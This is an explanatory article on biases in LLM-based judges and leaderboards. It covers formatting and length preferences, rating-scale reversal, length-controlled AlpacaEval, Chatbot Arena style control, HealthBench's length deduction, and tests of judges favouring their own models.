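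This check is too small to settle much. With 60 human verdicts, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way, so the judge at 73% may not differ from people, though the one at 97% clearly does. One of the two readers also designed the study. The human rate of 57% corresponds to a bias score of about +0.14. If that is a fair estimate of what readers want, most of the +0.68 to +0.76 that Claude and the Gemini models showed is excess.

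### Starting from disagreements with people

Soumik chose in advance which features to test. In November 2026, researchers from Microsoft and Yonsei University published *Auditing the Judge*, which describes a method for finding features to test. The method first searches cases where the judge and people disagree for features that might explain the disagreement. It then takes cases where they agreed, edits the answers to change one feature, and measures how the judge's decisions shift.

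EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* reports that the researchers started from 1,830 disagreements in five public datasets. The table shows how often, on average, changing each feature reversed the verdict.

| Feature | Verdicts reversed |
|---|---|
| Comprehensive list | 28.6% |
| Focus on implementation | 19.6% |
| Professional tone | 15.4% |
| Technical jargon | 8.3% |
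| Narrative structure | 7.9% |

The mean over all five features is 16.0%. The article's subheading gives it as 28.6%, but the article's breakdown lists that figure for lists alone. For GPT-4o, lists reversed 39.4% of verdicts, and changes in length reversed 36.6% in a separate set of cases.

These results can be consistent with Soumik's finding that GPT-4o was almost neutral about markdown, because a reversal rate counts changes in either direction, while opposite changes cancel out in Soumik's score. If a judge switched towards the list in 20% of cases and away from it in 19%, it would have a high reversal rate and almost no net preference. A model whose answers are full of lists would gain very little from that judge.

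The edits may also change an answer's content. Turning an answer into a comprehensive list can easily add points that the original lacked, and focusing it on implementation affects what it says as much as how it says it. EconoTimes doesn't report how often reversals occur in repeat runs without edits, so some of the reversals may be noise. The ranking of the five features is probably more reliable than the percentages.

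### Emotional tone and newer judges

The judges that Soumik tested are now more than a year old. Lukassen and colleagues ran nine of CALM's tests, plus three of their own, on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer rather than text. The 2026 language models hardly ever changed their verdict when the answers swapped places, whereas all eight decision models did.

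Every decision model was biased on at least three of the twelve tests. Emotional tone had the largest effect. When the better of two answers was given a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, the accuracy of a typical decision model fell from 99% to 42%. Both answers in these pairs were correct, and the better one was better only because it was clearer. A reader might reasonably dislike an angry explanation of a sum, so some of the models' choices may not be mistakes. The 2026 language models were less biased overall, but the same prompts tended to mislead both kinds of judge.

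Decision models cost 37 times less to run than the 2026 language models, so benchmark designers have a strong incentive to adopt them. Switching to a cheaper judge could make tone affect rankings more, even if the rubric stayed the same.

A newer or more capable judge isn't necessarily less biased. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested 12 kinds of bias, including length, and found that strong judges such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet were highly susceptible to several. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) found that replacing a judge with a newer version can raise or lower scores and change how answers rank. Soumik's figures are therefore good evidence that judges can have large formatting biases, but poor estimates of the bias of any judge in use today. Researchers who run a benchmark need to repeat the test on the exact judge they use.

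### Bias inside the judge

Rewriting experiments show that a judge's score changes, but they don't show what happens inside the model. Xu and colleagues looked at activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it processes text. They had seven judges score answers from 1 to 10, using 4,500 questions with answers and versions that differed only in surface cues, such as length, tone, an added citation or a note about what other reviewers thought.

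Unfavourable cues had much larger effects than favourable ones. They lowered GPT-4.1's scores by 0.36 points on average and Llama-3.1-8B's by 0.85, while favourable cues raised them by 0.02 and 0.24. On Llama, adding a few explanatory phrases or scholarly terms raised the score by less than 0.2 points.

For three open models, the researchers compared activations with and without a cue and found a direction in which the cue tended to move them. They then changed the activations themselves:

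new activations = old activations + α × bias direction,

where α sets the strength. With a positive α, the judge scored an unedited answer as if it contained the cue. With a negative α, it scored an answer containing the cue almost as if the cue were absent. Changes of the same size in random directions had less than about a tenth of the effect. A direction belonging to another kind of bias worked better than a random one, but only about half as well as the right one, so the biases seem to be related but distinct.

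This is strong evidence that the score shifts have a systematic cause inside the judge. It is weaker evidence of how common the shifts are, because Xu and colleagues estimated the directions from cases in which the score had moved substantially. The cues did not include Markdown, and the steering experiments covered three kinds of unfavourable cue. The researchers also say that other mechanisms inside the judge might produce the same bias.

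A simple predictor that used the bias directions in the activations could also predict which answers would lose points because of a cue, even on three benchmarks not used to train it. Given one answer that would lose points and one that wouldn't, it ranked them correctly 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a language model that used only the text. A benchmark team could use the predictor to flag doubtful scores, but it would need access to the judge's internals, which companies don't normally provide for their proprietary models.

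### Reversing the rating scale

The form of the rubric, like the form of the answer, can affect the score. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim et al., November 2026) tested whether judges follow the descriptions on a rating scale or are drawn to particular numbers. It kept the criteria the same but reversed the scale, so that 1 rather than 5 meant excellent. A judge that had given an answer 4 should now give it 2, which converts back to 4 (6 − 2). If the judge still gives 4, the converted score is 2.

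Kim and colleagues also compared this with how often each judge repeated its own score on the normal scale. On one test of summaries, the comparison showed that the reversal affected Gemma-4-31B more than GPT-5.4, although the two had similar agreement after it. Gemma-4-31B repeated its score 97.7% of the time on the normal scale but agreed with itself only 80.8% of the time after the reversal, a drop of 17 percentage points. GPT-5.4 went from 86.2% to 81.9%, a drop of only 4 points.

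Across seven judges and five benchmarks, agreement fell in 34 of 35 combinations, and by more than 2 points in 30 of them. The drop tended to be smaller when the judge could check an answer against a source text and larger for broad qualities such as coherence. On BiGGen-Bench, where each task has its own rubric, reversing the scale changed which model came first for two of the seven judges and left the whole ranking unchanged for the other five.

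This experiment shows that an arbitrary choice in the rubric can decide a close comparison. It doesn't show that any response style has an advantage, because the answers never changed. Kim and colleagues didn't test whether yes-or-no criteria have a similar problem.

### Attempts to correct the judge

Soumik also compared nine ways of running a judge, including a plain prompt. The method that did best on ordinary questions combined a five-part rubric, step-by-step reasoning and a second run with the answers in the opposite order. If the two runs disagreed, the result was a tie. The table compares this method with a plain prompt on the length pairs described above and on 400 pairs from MT-Bench, a set of conversations with human verdicts.

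| Judge | Agreement with people: plain | Combined | Length preference: plain | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 69.5% | −0.12 | +0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 71.0% | +0.24 | +0.36 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0% | 69.5% | +0.44 | +0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.7% | −0.04 | +0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 65.5% | +0.40 | +0.32 |

Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with people considerably more often, and those gains remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But four of the five judges also moved towards longer answers. The preference for markdown hardly changed, rising from +0.68 to +0.73 for Claude and falling from +0.76 to +0.74 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Step-by-step reasoning alone lowered it to +0.49 for Claude and +0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

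A judge can agree more with people without being less biased, because people's votes can also follow surface features. Chen and colleagues found that a predictor using only surface form could reproduce 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. A judge may match those votes more closely partly because it, like the voters, favours longer answers.

The best method also depends on the questions. On LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better and the other has superficial appeal, judging each pair in both orders and declaring a tie when the verdicts differed lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.4% to 62.3%. A tie is always wrong on such a test, so this discarded some correct verdicts. Step-by-step reasoning raised Claude's accuracy there from 74.0% to 87.0%.

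Other corrections work on the scores or the test data. *Auditing the Judge* uses regression to estimate how much each feature influenced a decision, then removes the estimated influence without retraining the judge. EconoTimes reports that this corrected about 31.8% of the shifts caused by bias. Leaderboards can apply regression to their data in a similar way. Kim and colleagues averaged scores from the normal and reversed scales, which raised agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 cases, usually only slightly, but doubled the amount of judging required.

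A correction for length can also go too far. RewardBench, a test of models that score answers, kept the preferred answer no longer than the rejected one in some pairs. Chen and colleagues found that picking the shorter answer was then right 59.7% of the time.

### From a judge's bias to a model's lead

A judge's preference for markdown gives a model an advantage only if the model uses markdown more than its rivals do. Suppose models X and Y use it in shares p_X and p_Y of their answers. Let b be the judge's bias score, and let c be the share of pairs in which the answers are otherwise so close that layout can decide the verdict. In a pairwise comparison, X's expected score then changes by about

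c × b × (p_X − p_Y) / 2.

The division by 2 is needed because b is the difference between wins and losses, and a model with equal wins and losses has an expected score of 50%. Pairs in which both models use markdown, or neither does, have no effect.

The table applies this to two equally capable models, using Soumik's bias scores for Claude Sonnet 4 (+0.68) and GPT-4o (+0.10). The other inputs are invented. The last column converts X's expected score into a lead on the Elo scale.

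| Judge's bias | Markdown use, X and Y | Close pairs | X's expected score | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.68 | 80% and 30% | 100% | 67.0% | 123 |
| +0.68 | 80% and 30% | 30% | 55.1% | 36 |
| +0.68 | 80% and 70% | 30% | 51.0% | 7 |
| +0.10 | 80% and 30% | 30% | 50.8% | 5 |

The first row overstates the effect on a real benchmark because it assumes that every pair is as evenly matched as Soumik's. With a more realistic share of close pairs, the same bias gives a 36-point lead, which could still decide first place. If the two models format their answers in much the same way, or the judge is nearly neutral, the advantage almost disappears. If readers have a justified preference of +0.14, only the remaining 0.54 counts as bias, which accounts for about 28 of the 36 points in the second row.

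The share of close pairs is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. Lukassen and colleagues found that most cues mainly changed verdicts for which a decision model's confidence was already low, which supports restricting the effect to close pairs. The exception was emotional tone, which often overturned verdicts that had almost always been right.

The bias score should also come from questions like those on the benchmark. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, Soumik's bias score of +1.00 for mathematics would give X an expected score of 57.5% under the assumptions of the second row, while the bias score of 0.00 for creative writing would give it no advantage. Anyone with the models' answers can avoid most of this estimation by converting all the answers to the same format, checking that no content has changed, and running the judge again. The change in X's lead then directly measures the effect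 of its formatting.

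## Statistical adjustment for length and formatting

Leaderboard operators can adjust for length and formatting by re-analysing the verdicts they already have. They estimate how strongly each is associated with winning, then calculate how the models would rank if their answers had been alike in those respects. This avoids the expense of reformatting answers and running the judge again, which is hardly practical when the verdicts came from members of the public. Some benchmarks simply deduct a fixed number of points for long answers.

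### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval automatically tests how well chat models follow instructions. A model answers 805 instructions, and a judge compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo. The judge, which also runs on GPT-4 Turbo, gives a probability that the model's answer is better. The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities, so the baseline scores 50% against itself.

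*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model could raise its win rate simply by writing more. The baseline model won 22.9% of the time against its own standard answers when told to be as concise as possible, and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. In slightly simplified notation, the probability that model m beats baseline b on instruction x is

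P(m beats b) = σ((θ_m − θ_b) + φ_m × tanh(d/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × h_x),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns any number into a probability. The formula adds three terms:

- θ_m − θ_b is the difference in general quality between the model and the baseline.
- φ_m × tanh(d/s) is the effect of length. Here d is how much longer the model's answer is, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ_m measures how strongly the verdicts on this model follow length. The tanh function levels off at −1 and 1, so beyond a certain point extra text has almost no further effect.
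- (ψ_m − ψ_b) × h_x allows for the difficulty of the instruction, h_x, which may affect the two models differently.

After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set d to zero, which removes the length term, and average the resulting predictions over all instructions. The result estimates how often the judge would have preferred the model's answer if both answers had been equally long. For example, if the quality and difficulty terms add up to 0.2 on some instruction and the length term adds 0.5, the model's predicted chance of winning is σ(0.7), or 67%. Without the length term, it is σ(0.2), or 55%.

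The adjustment changed the leaderboard of March 2024 considerably.

| Model | Average length (characters) | Win rate | Length-controlled | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0% | 40.4% | up 5 |
| Mistral Large | 1,362 | 21.4% | 32.7% | up 10 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% | up 20 |
| Snorkel-Mistral (best of 16) | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% | down 8 |
| Contextual-KTO-Mistral | 2,521 | 33.2% | 29.7% | down 8 |

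Before the adjustment, two small open models had beaten Claude 3 Opus. Dubois and colleagues consider the changes consistent with the idea that developers of open models had exploited the judge's bias toward long answers. After the adjustment, telling the baseline model to be brief or detailed also affected its score much less, with a range of only 41.9% to 51.6%. Some models' scores still depended on these instructions. Claude 2.1 scored 18.2% when told to be concise and 30.3% when told to be verbose, either because the regression removed too little of the length bias or because the detailed answers were better.

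Dubois and colleagues compared the new ranking with Chatbot Arena's to support their claim that it was more accurate. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, but the p-value was 0.07, so the improvement may be partly luck. The Arena is also an imperfect standard because its voters favoured long answers too.

Developers can exploit the length adjustment itself. Suppose a developer cuts nearly all of a model's answers to a few characters and leaves only the best ones at full length. Because the short answers lose and the full-length ones win, the regression attributes the losses to shortness. When Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%. They then added a penalty on large values of φ_m, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model's quality before length. This reduced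 the manipulated score to 12.2%, which is still more than three times the raw win rate.

### Style control on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena there is no fixed baseline, because any model can meet any other. Its ranking uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every model a strength β and sets

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B).

This is the Elo formula on a different scale, with one unit of β equal to 400/ln 10, or about 174 Elo points. Instead of updating after each vote, a Bradley-Terry fit uses all the votes at once and finds the strengths that make them most likely. Style control adds a term for how the two answers differ in style:

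P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ·z).

Here z is a list of style differences between the two answers, and γ is a list of coefficients that measure how much each difference affects the vote. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, chose four features in 2024: length in tokens (words or pieces of words), and the numbers of markdown headers, lists and bold passages. They defined the length feature as

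(len_A − len_B) / (len_A + len_B).

If A's answer has 600 tokens and B's has 400, the length feature is (600 − 400)/(600 + 400) = 0.2. Dividing by the total makes the difference proportional, so a 20-token gap gives 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens.

The Arena then normalises each feature so that the coefficients are comparable. If the standard deviation of the length feature were 0.25 (an invented figure), the pair of 600 and 400 tokens would have a normalised difference of 0.2/0.25 = 0.8. With the published length coefficient of 0.249, length would add 0.249 × 0.8 ≈ 0.2 to A's log-odds of winning. If the models are equally strong and format their answers alike, A should then win 55% of such comparisons, equivalent to a lead of 35 Elo points. The style-controlled ranking omits this term and orders the models by β alone.

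The regression can separate strength from length only if the length difference varies between comparisons. Suppose A and B meet 1,000 times. A's answer is longer in 900 comparisons, of which A wins 65%, and shorter in the other 100, of which it wins 45%. Overall, A wins 63% of the time and leads by 92 Elo points. To keep the sum simple, let z be 1 when A's answer is longer and −1 when it is shorter. The fit must then satisfy

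σ(β_A − β_B + γ) = 0.65 and σ(β_A − β_B − γ) = 0.45,

which gives β_A − β_B = 0.21 and γ = 0.41. At equal length, A would win 55% of the time, and its lead would shrink from 92 points to 36.

This method compares A with itself on different questions, so length does not appear to cause wins merely because strong models tend to write long answers. The estimate can still be wrong if A writes long answers on exactly those questions where its answers have more substance. Refusals cause a similar problem because they are usually short and often lose. A regression without a feature for refusal will attribute some of those losses to length.

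### What moved on the Arena

*Does style matter?* lists the fitted coefficients. It is a version of the same article on the site of LMSYS, the research group that started the Arena.

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and markdown | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

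Length is the dominant feature. When the regression leaves it out, the coefficient for lists is more than three times as large, because long answers tend to contain more lists and the list coefficient then includes part of the effect of length. Anything else that comes with long answers, such as extra facts, could inflate the length coefficient in the same way.

Markdown influenced most of Soumik's judges more than length did, but those judges were models, whereas the Arena's voters are people. The Arena's length coefficient also includes the value of any facts in the extra text, an effect that Soumik's experiments were designed to exclude.

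Controlling for style had very different effects on individual models. These are some of the ranks in the overall table, where models can share a place:

| Model | No control | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

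After adjustment for length and formatting, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini moved from a tie for sixth place to fourth, eleventh and eighteenth. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second place to a tie for first. Style could explain much of the order further down the table, but not first place, since the overall leader stayed the same.

Claude 3 Opus gained eight places when the regression controlled for markdown alone but only two when it controlled for length alone, so a model's adjusted rank depends on which features the analyst includes. The larger gain from controlling for markdown fits Sun and colleagues' finding that Claude's answers from that period were plainly formatted.

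### Loading time on SEAL Showdown

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, built style control into the main ranking of its leaderboard, SEAL Showdown. Users chat with a model of their choice and are sometimes invited to compare its next answer with one from another model. In the *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), answers 2,000 tokens shorter than the competing answer won only 20% of the time, while those 2,000 tokens longer won 67%.

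Showdown uses the same kind of regression as the Arena, with features for length, markdown and loading time, and an extra term for whether a model was already in use. Without style control, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first and GPT-5 Chat shared second place. With all the controls, GPT-5 Chat ranked first and Gemini 2.5 Pro fourth. Controlling for length alone also moved Gemini to fourth, so much of its original lead came from long answers, or from whatever made users like them.

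OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini tended to rank low on Showdown, and they did not consistently format their answers in markdown when called through OpenAI's API. The markdown control partly corrects for this technical problem. Controlling for markdown alone raised o3 from ninth place to fifth, but it stayed ninth when all the controls were applied together.

Loading time is harder to interpret. Users tended to prefer the answer that took longer to arrive. Scale AI suggests that they may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but adds that an unmeasured factor could be responsible. One possibility is that some models spend extra computation on reasoning before they answer, which makes them slower and can make their answers better. When Scale AI controlled only for loading time, the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 fell from second place to seventh, while the version without extended thinking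 fell from second to fourth. Yet thinking versions of Claude did beat their non-thinking counterparts on the more difficult prompts. If longer reasoning sometimes makes slow answers better, controlling for loading time also removes part of a real difference in capability.

### HealthBench's fixed deduction

With criterion-by-criterion marking there are no pairwise votes to feed into a Bradley-Terry regression. For HealthBench, OpenAI's public evaluation code, simple-evals, uses a length adjustment instead:

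adjusted score = raw score − r × (L − 2,000)/500,

where L is the length of an answer in characters and r is the number of points for every 500 characters. Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026), in *MeditronFO*, give the rate in the code as 1.47 points. An answer of 3,000 characters therefore loses 2.94 points, and one of 1,000 characters gains 2.94.

Using 2,000 characters as the neutral point does not affect the ranking, because moving it to 3,000 would raise every model's score by the same 2.94 points. The neutral point matters only when comparing an adjusted score with an unadjusted one. The rate matters much more, because it determines how many points a concise model gains on a wordy one.

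The rate also determines whether adding a doubtful sentence still raises the expected score. In the earlier example of the woman with diabetes, such a sentence added an average of 0.4 points out of a possible 22, or 1.8 points on the 100-point scale. At a deduction of 1.47 points per 500 characters, the sentence would have to be more than 600 characters long to cancel that gain. A typical sentence is much shorter, so a model can still raise its score on average by adding one more piece of advice. The deduction mainly lowers the score for text that has almost no chance of meeting a criterion.

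OpenAI appears to use different length-adjustment rates for two versions of the benchmark. For HealthBench Professional, a newer test that draws on clinicians' conversations with AI, the results site LLM Reference lists GPT-5.6 Terra with a raw score of 62.4 and answers averaging 3,618 characters. Its adjusted score fits a rate of 1.47 points per 500 characters, which takes off 4.8 points. For the original HealthBench, the top entry on LLM Reference has a raw score of 55.6, an average length of 1,764 characters and an adjusted score of 57.0. Its answers averaged 236 characters below the neutral point and it gained 1.4 points, which implies a rate of about 3 points per 500 characters. Rounding leaves some uncertainty, but a rate of 1.47 would have added only 0.7 points.

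### One improvement at two rates

Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues' results show how much this choice matters. They gave Apertus-70B, an open language model, further training on medical questions and answers. Its raw score on the original HealthBench rose from 39.4 to 49.3. Adjusting at the 1.47 rate lowered these scores to 35.7 and 40.3. The deductions of 3.7 and 9.0 points correspond to average answer lengths of about 3,250 characters before the training and 5,060 after it. The last row of the table applies the rate of 3 to the same answers.

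| Score | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 39.4 | 49.3 | +9.9 |
| Adjusted at 1.47 points | 35.7 | 40.3 | +4.6 |
| Adjusted at 3 points | 31.9 | 30.9 | −1.0 |

The medical answers are the same in every row. At the lower rate, about half of the improvement remains. At the higher rate, which seems to apply to this version of HealthBench, the training made the model slightly worse.

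Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues scored the answers with Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, whereas the official judge for HealthBench Professional is GPT-5.4. Judges differ widely in how much they favour longer answers, so a rate that suits one may not suit another. Before using either rate, researchers should estimate how length and score are related under their own judge.

The adjustment also reversed the ranking of two finished models. A version of Gemma-3-27B with the same medical training beat Google's MedGemma-27B by 1.4 points before the adjustment and lost by 2.2 points after it. All six models that received the training scored higher than before on the raw measure. After adjustment at 1.47 points, four still showed a significant gain and two a significant loss.

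### Current models on HealthBench Professional

In *InclusionMed*, Nie, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested 22 recent models on HealthBench Professional, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Their scores for medical specialties include the length adjustment, but their pass rates for different kinds of criteria do not, so readers can roughly compare results before and after the adjustment.

| Model | Completeness criteria, unadjusted | Accuracy criteria, unadjusted | Internal medicine, adjusted |
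|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.2% | 77.4% | 63.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 73.9% | 75.6% | 65.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 66.3% | 69.3% | 56.3 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 74.7% | 65.1% | 41.4 |

With the adjustment, GPT-6 Astra scores higher than Claude Opus 5.5 in all six named specialties. Without it, Claude passes more of the criteria for accuracy, completeness and practical usefulness, which make up about 77% of the criteria in the five tests that *InclusionMed* combines. Weighting all eight kinds of criteria by how common they are in those tests gives Claude an average of roughly 79% and GPT-6 Astra 76%. The adjustment therefore seems to reverse the order of the two models, and the natural explanation is that Claude's longer answers cover more points.

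That explanation is probably incomplete, because the pass rates and scores also use different formulas. Under the same weighting, Grok 4.7's pass rate is only about one percentage point higher than Qwen3.8 Max's, but its adjusted score is at least 13.8 points higher in every named specialty. At 1.47 points per 500 characters, length alone would account for this only if Qwen's answers were more than 4,000 characters longer than Grok's. Differences in how the formulas treat negative criteria may explain some of the gap.

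Small adjustments can matter even more on the original HealthBench, where the scores of eight models in one trial had a standard deviation of no more than 4 points. *InclusionMed* left HealthBench out of its index because the test separated the models too weakly. If two models' responses differ in length by 1,000 characters, adjusting for length changes the gap between their scores by 3 points at the lower rate and 6 at the higher one.

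### When length carries substance

The main objection to all these methods is that a long answer may be better because of what it contains. Dubois and colleagues treat length as a mediator, meaning that a model affects the length of its answers, which in turn affects the verdict. But length can affect the verdict either because the judge favours longer text or because the extra text contains facts that the user needs. Setting the length difference to zero removes both effects, although only the first is a bias.

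In an invented example, 500 extra characters gain 1 point because the judge favours long answers, and another 4 points if they contain useful advice. If half of the extra text on a leaderboard is useful, a regression will estimate the value of 500 characters at about 1 + 4/2 = 3 points. The example compares three models, one that writes concise answers and two that each write 500 characters more.

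| Extra 500 characters | Real improvement | Raw gain | Gain after deducting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Useful advice | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Padding | 0 | 1 | −2 |

The model with useful advice gets only half the credit it deserves, and the model with padding loses points even though the padding did not harm its content. Both score 2 points too low relative to the concise model. Deducting 1 point, the size of the judge's bias, would have given all three the right score.

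Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues' data suggest that useful content accounts for much of the effect of length on HealthBench. For four of the six models they trained, the share of completeness criteria met rose by 19 to 32 percentage points, and accuracy improved by 4 to 7 points. The longer answers contained more of what the physicians who wrote the rubric had asked for. However, communication quality fell for four models, so some of the extra text made the answers worse for the reader.

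HealthBench's formula gives no credit for empty text unless the judge makes a mistake, so the part of the length effect that is pure bias may be small. Researchers could measure it by adding 500 characters of padding to a set of answers and scoring them again. If scores rose by only 0.2 points, a deduction of 1.47 or 3 points would mostly penalise answers for taking up the reader's time. Such a penalty may be reasonable, since a busy doctor prefers a short answer to a long one with the same facts. But choosing its size requires a judgement about what readers want, which a regression on past scores cannot provide.

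Adjustment can also remove too little. Counting headers and lists does not capture a friendly tone, confident wording or a habit of restating the question, so a model can keep any advantage it gets from these. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is observational and give the example of a reasoning question, where a model that explains its steps may write a longer and better answer. They planned randomised trials to separate the effects of length and quality. Rewriting experiments like those in the previous section serve the same purpose.

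### When length explains little

In some settings, length has only a weak effect. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues report that the ranking on MedArena, where clinicians compare answers from two models, stays stable after controls for length and formatting. They also measured the effect of length in their own test, AutoMOOVE, where judges compare answers to 516 short patient cases. When a version of Gemma-3-27B with their medical training faced MedGemma-27B, the correlation between the judge's preference and the relative length of the answers was 0.13 or 0.14, depending on the judge, so length accounts for about 2% of the variation in preference.

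A panel of three judges preferred the newly trained version of Apertus-70B to the original 89.7% of the time, and the correlation between judge preference and the difference in answer length was close to zero. This is some evidence that the training improved the answers as well as lengthening them, but it doesn't rule out an effect of length. If the trained model wrote about 50% more on every question, a constant bonus for length would raise its win rate without producing any correlation.

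Since nobody knows the right deduction for a given judge, it helps to calculate how large it would have to be to erase a lead:

break-even rate = raw lead / (difference in length / 500).

The break-even rate for the two versions of Apertus-70B is 9.9/3.62, or about 2.7 points per 500 characters, so the gain for Apertus survives any smaller deduction. For the trained Gemma-3-27B and MedGemma-27B, the change from a lead of 1.4 points to a deficit of 2.2 implies a length difference of about 1,200 characters. The break-even rate is therefore only about 0.6 points per 500 characters, and even a mild deduction erases Gemma's lead.

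## Tests of whether judges favour their own models

Adjustments for length and formatting apply the same rule to every model, so they can't remove self-preference, the advantage that a judge gives only to itself or related models. This matters in practice because benchmark designers like to use the strongest available model as the judge, and that model is usually also one of the models being tested.

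A judge's scores alone don't show whether it favours its own answers, so a test of self-preference also needs an independent measure of quality and a comparison with how the judge treats other models. Suppose a judge gives its own answers 80 points on average and a rival's answers 70. If careful human readers would give the same scores, the judge is right. If they would give 70 and 60, the judge is lenient, but the ten-point lead is real. If they would give both models 70, the judge has favoured itself.

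### Credit for failed criteria

Pombal and colleagues built such a test for rubrics. They look only at criteria that an answer truly fails, and count how often the judge marks them as met. This share is the overestimation rate. The test then compares two of these rates:

self-preference ratio = overestimation rate for the judge's own answers / average overestimation rate for unrelated models.

Suppose a judge's own answers fail 40 criteria and the judge wrongly passes 12 of them, a rate of 30%. It also wrongly passes 10 of the 100 criteria that model Y fails (10%) and 12 of the 60 that model Z fails (20%). The average for these two unrelated models is 15%, so the ratio of the judge's rate for its own answers to this average is 2. A judge that wrongly passed 30% of every model's failures would be lenient but wouldn't favour itself, so its ratio would be 1. Writing better answers doesn't raise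 a judge's ratio, because only failed criteria count.

The researchers used 12 models from five families, both to write answers and to judge them. On two benchmarks, software could determine which criteria each answer met. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas". LiveCodeBench tests whether code works, and this part of the study covered 177 problems with 5,685 tests. The judges had to predict whether the code in each answer would pass each test.

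On LiveCodeBench, eight of the 12 judges had a ratio significantly above 1. The table shows five judges. Its last column, calculated from the published counts, shows how much more credit each judge gave itself than it would have given an unrelated model with the same failures, as a share of all tests.

| Judge | Own failures passed | Unrelated models' failures passed | Ratio | Extra credit (points) |
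|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 | 2.1 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 | 2.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 | 7.3 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 | −0.2 |

The ratio measures how unevenly a judge treats models, not how many points its own model gains. GPT-5 has a high ratio, but it was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. It hardly ever passed another model's faulty code, so the denominator of its ratio is tiny. It also failed only 337 tests itself and wrongly passed 128 of them, so its extra credit is about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, although its ratio is 11 times as high. Llama 4 Maverick has a modest ratio but gained the most, because it failed many tests and judged them poorly.

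### Harder mistakes

Strong models may also make subtler mistakes. If GPT-5's faulty programs look almost right, any judge would pass more of them, and the ratio would exceed 1 without favouritism. The results partly support this explanation, as about 65% of GPT-5's failed tests were in programs that the 12 judges found hard to mark, compared with 19% for Gemma 3 4B, a small model.

Pombal and colleagues therefore grouped the programs by how accurately all the judges had marked them and recalculated the ratios. GPT-5's ratio was about 14 in the two hardest groups they report, 7.4 in the next, and zero in the easiest, because it passed none of its own failures there. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio stayed between 1.3 and 2.8.

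A stricter check used only tests that GPT-5 and one other strong model had both failed. On the 209 tests that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both failed, GPT-5 was 5.5 times as likely to pass its own program as Claude's. With Qwen 3 235B, the ratio was 12.3. Much of the original ratio of 20 therefore came from comparing GPT-5 with weaker models whose errors were easier to spot, but a large preference remained. Two programs can fail the same test for different reasons, so even this check doesn't make the mistakes equally hard to spot.

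Nine of the judges also had to guess whether they had written each program. Their combined ratio was 1.88 for programs they recognised as their own and 0.72 for those they did not, which fits the idea that judges favour what looks familiar. Across all 12 judges, the ratio was also higher for long programs, at 5.32 for the longest quarter of their own programs and 0.90 for the shortest, perhaps because long code is harder to check.

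The evidence from IFEval is much weaker. Eleven of the 12 ratios were above 1, but Pombal and colleagues found only two statistically significant. GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 comes from seven wrong verdicts on 32 failed instructions, and one fewer error would have lowered it to about 1.26. Also on IFEval, self-preference was considerably stronger when judges compared two answers directly than when they marked criteria or gave an overall score.

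### Reading a judge-by-model matrix

HealthBench has no program that can check its criteria, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority verdict of five judges, one from each family, as the reference. They then calculated how far each judge's score for each model departed from what one would expect:

deviation = (judge's score − reference score) − judge's average difference across all models.

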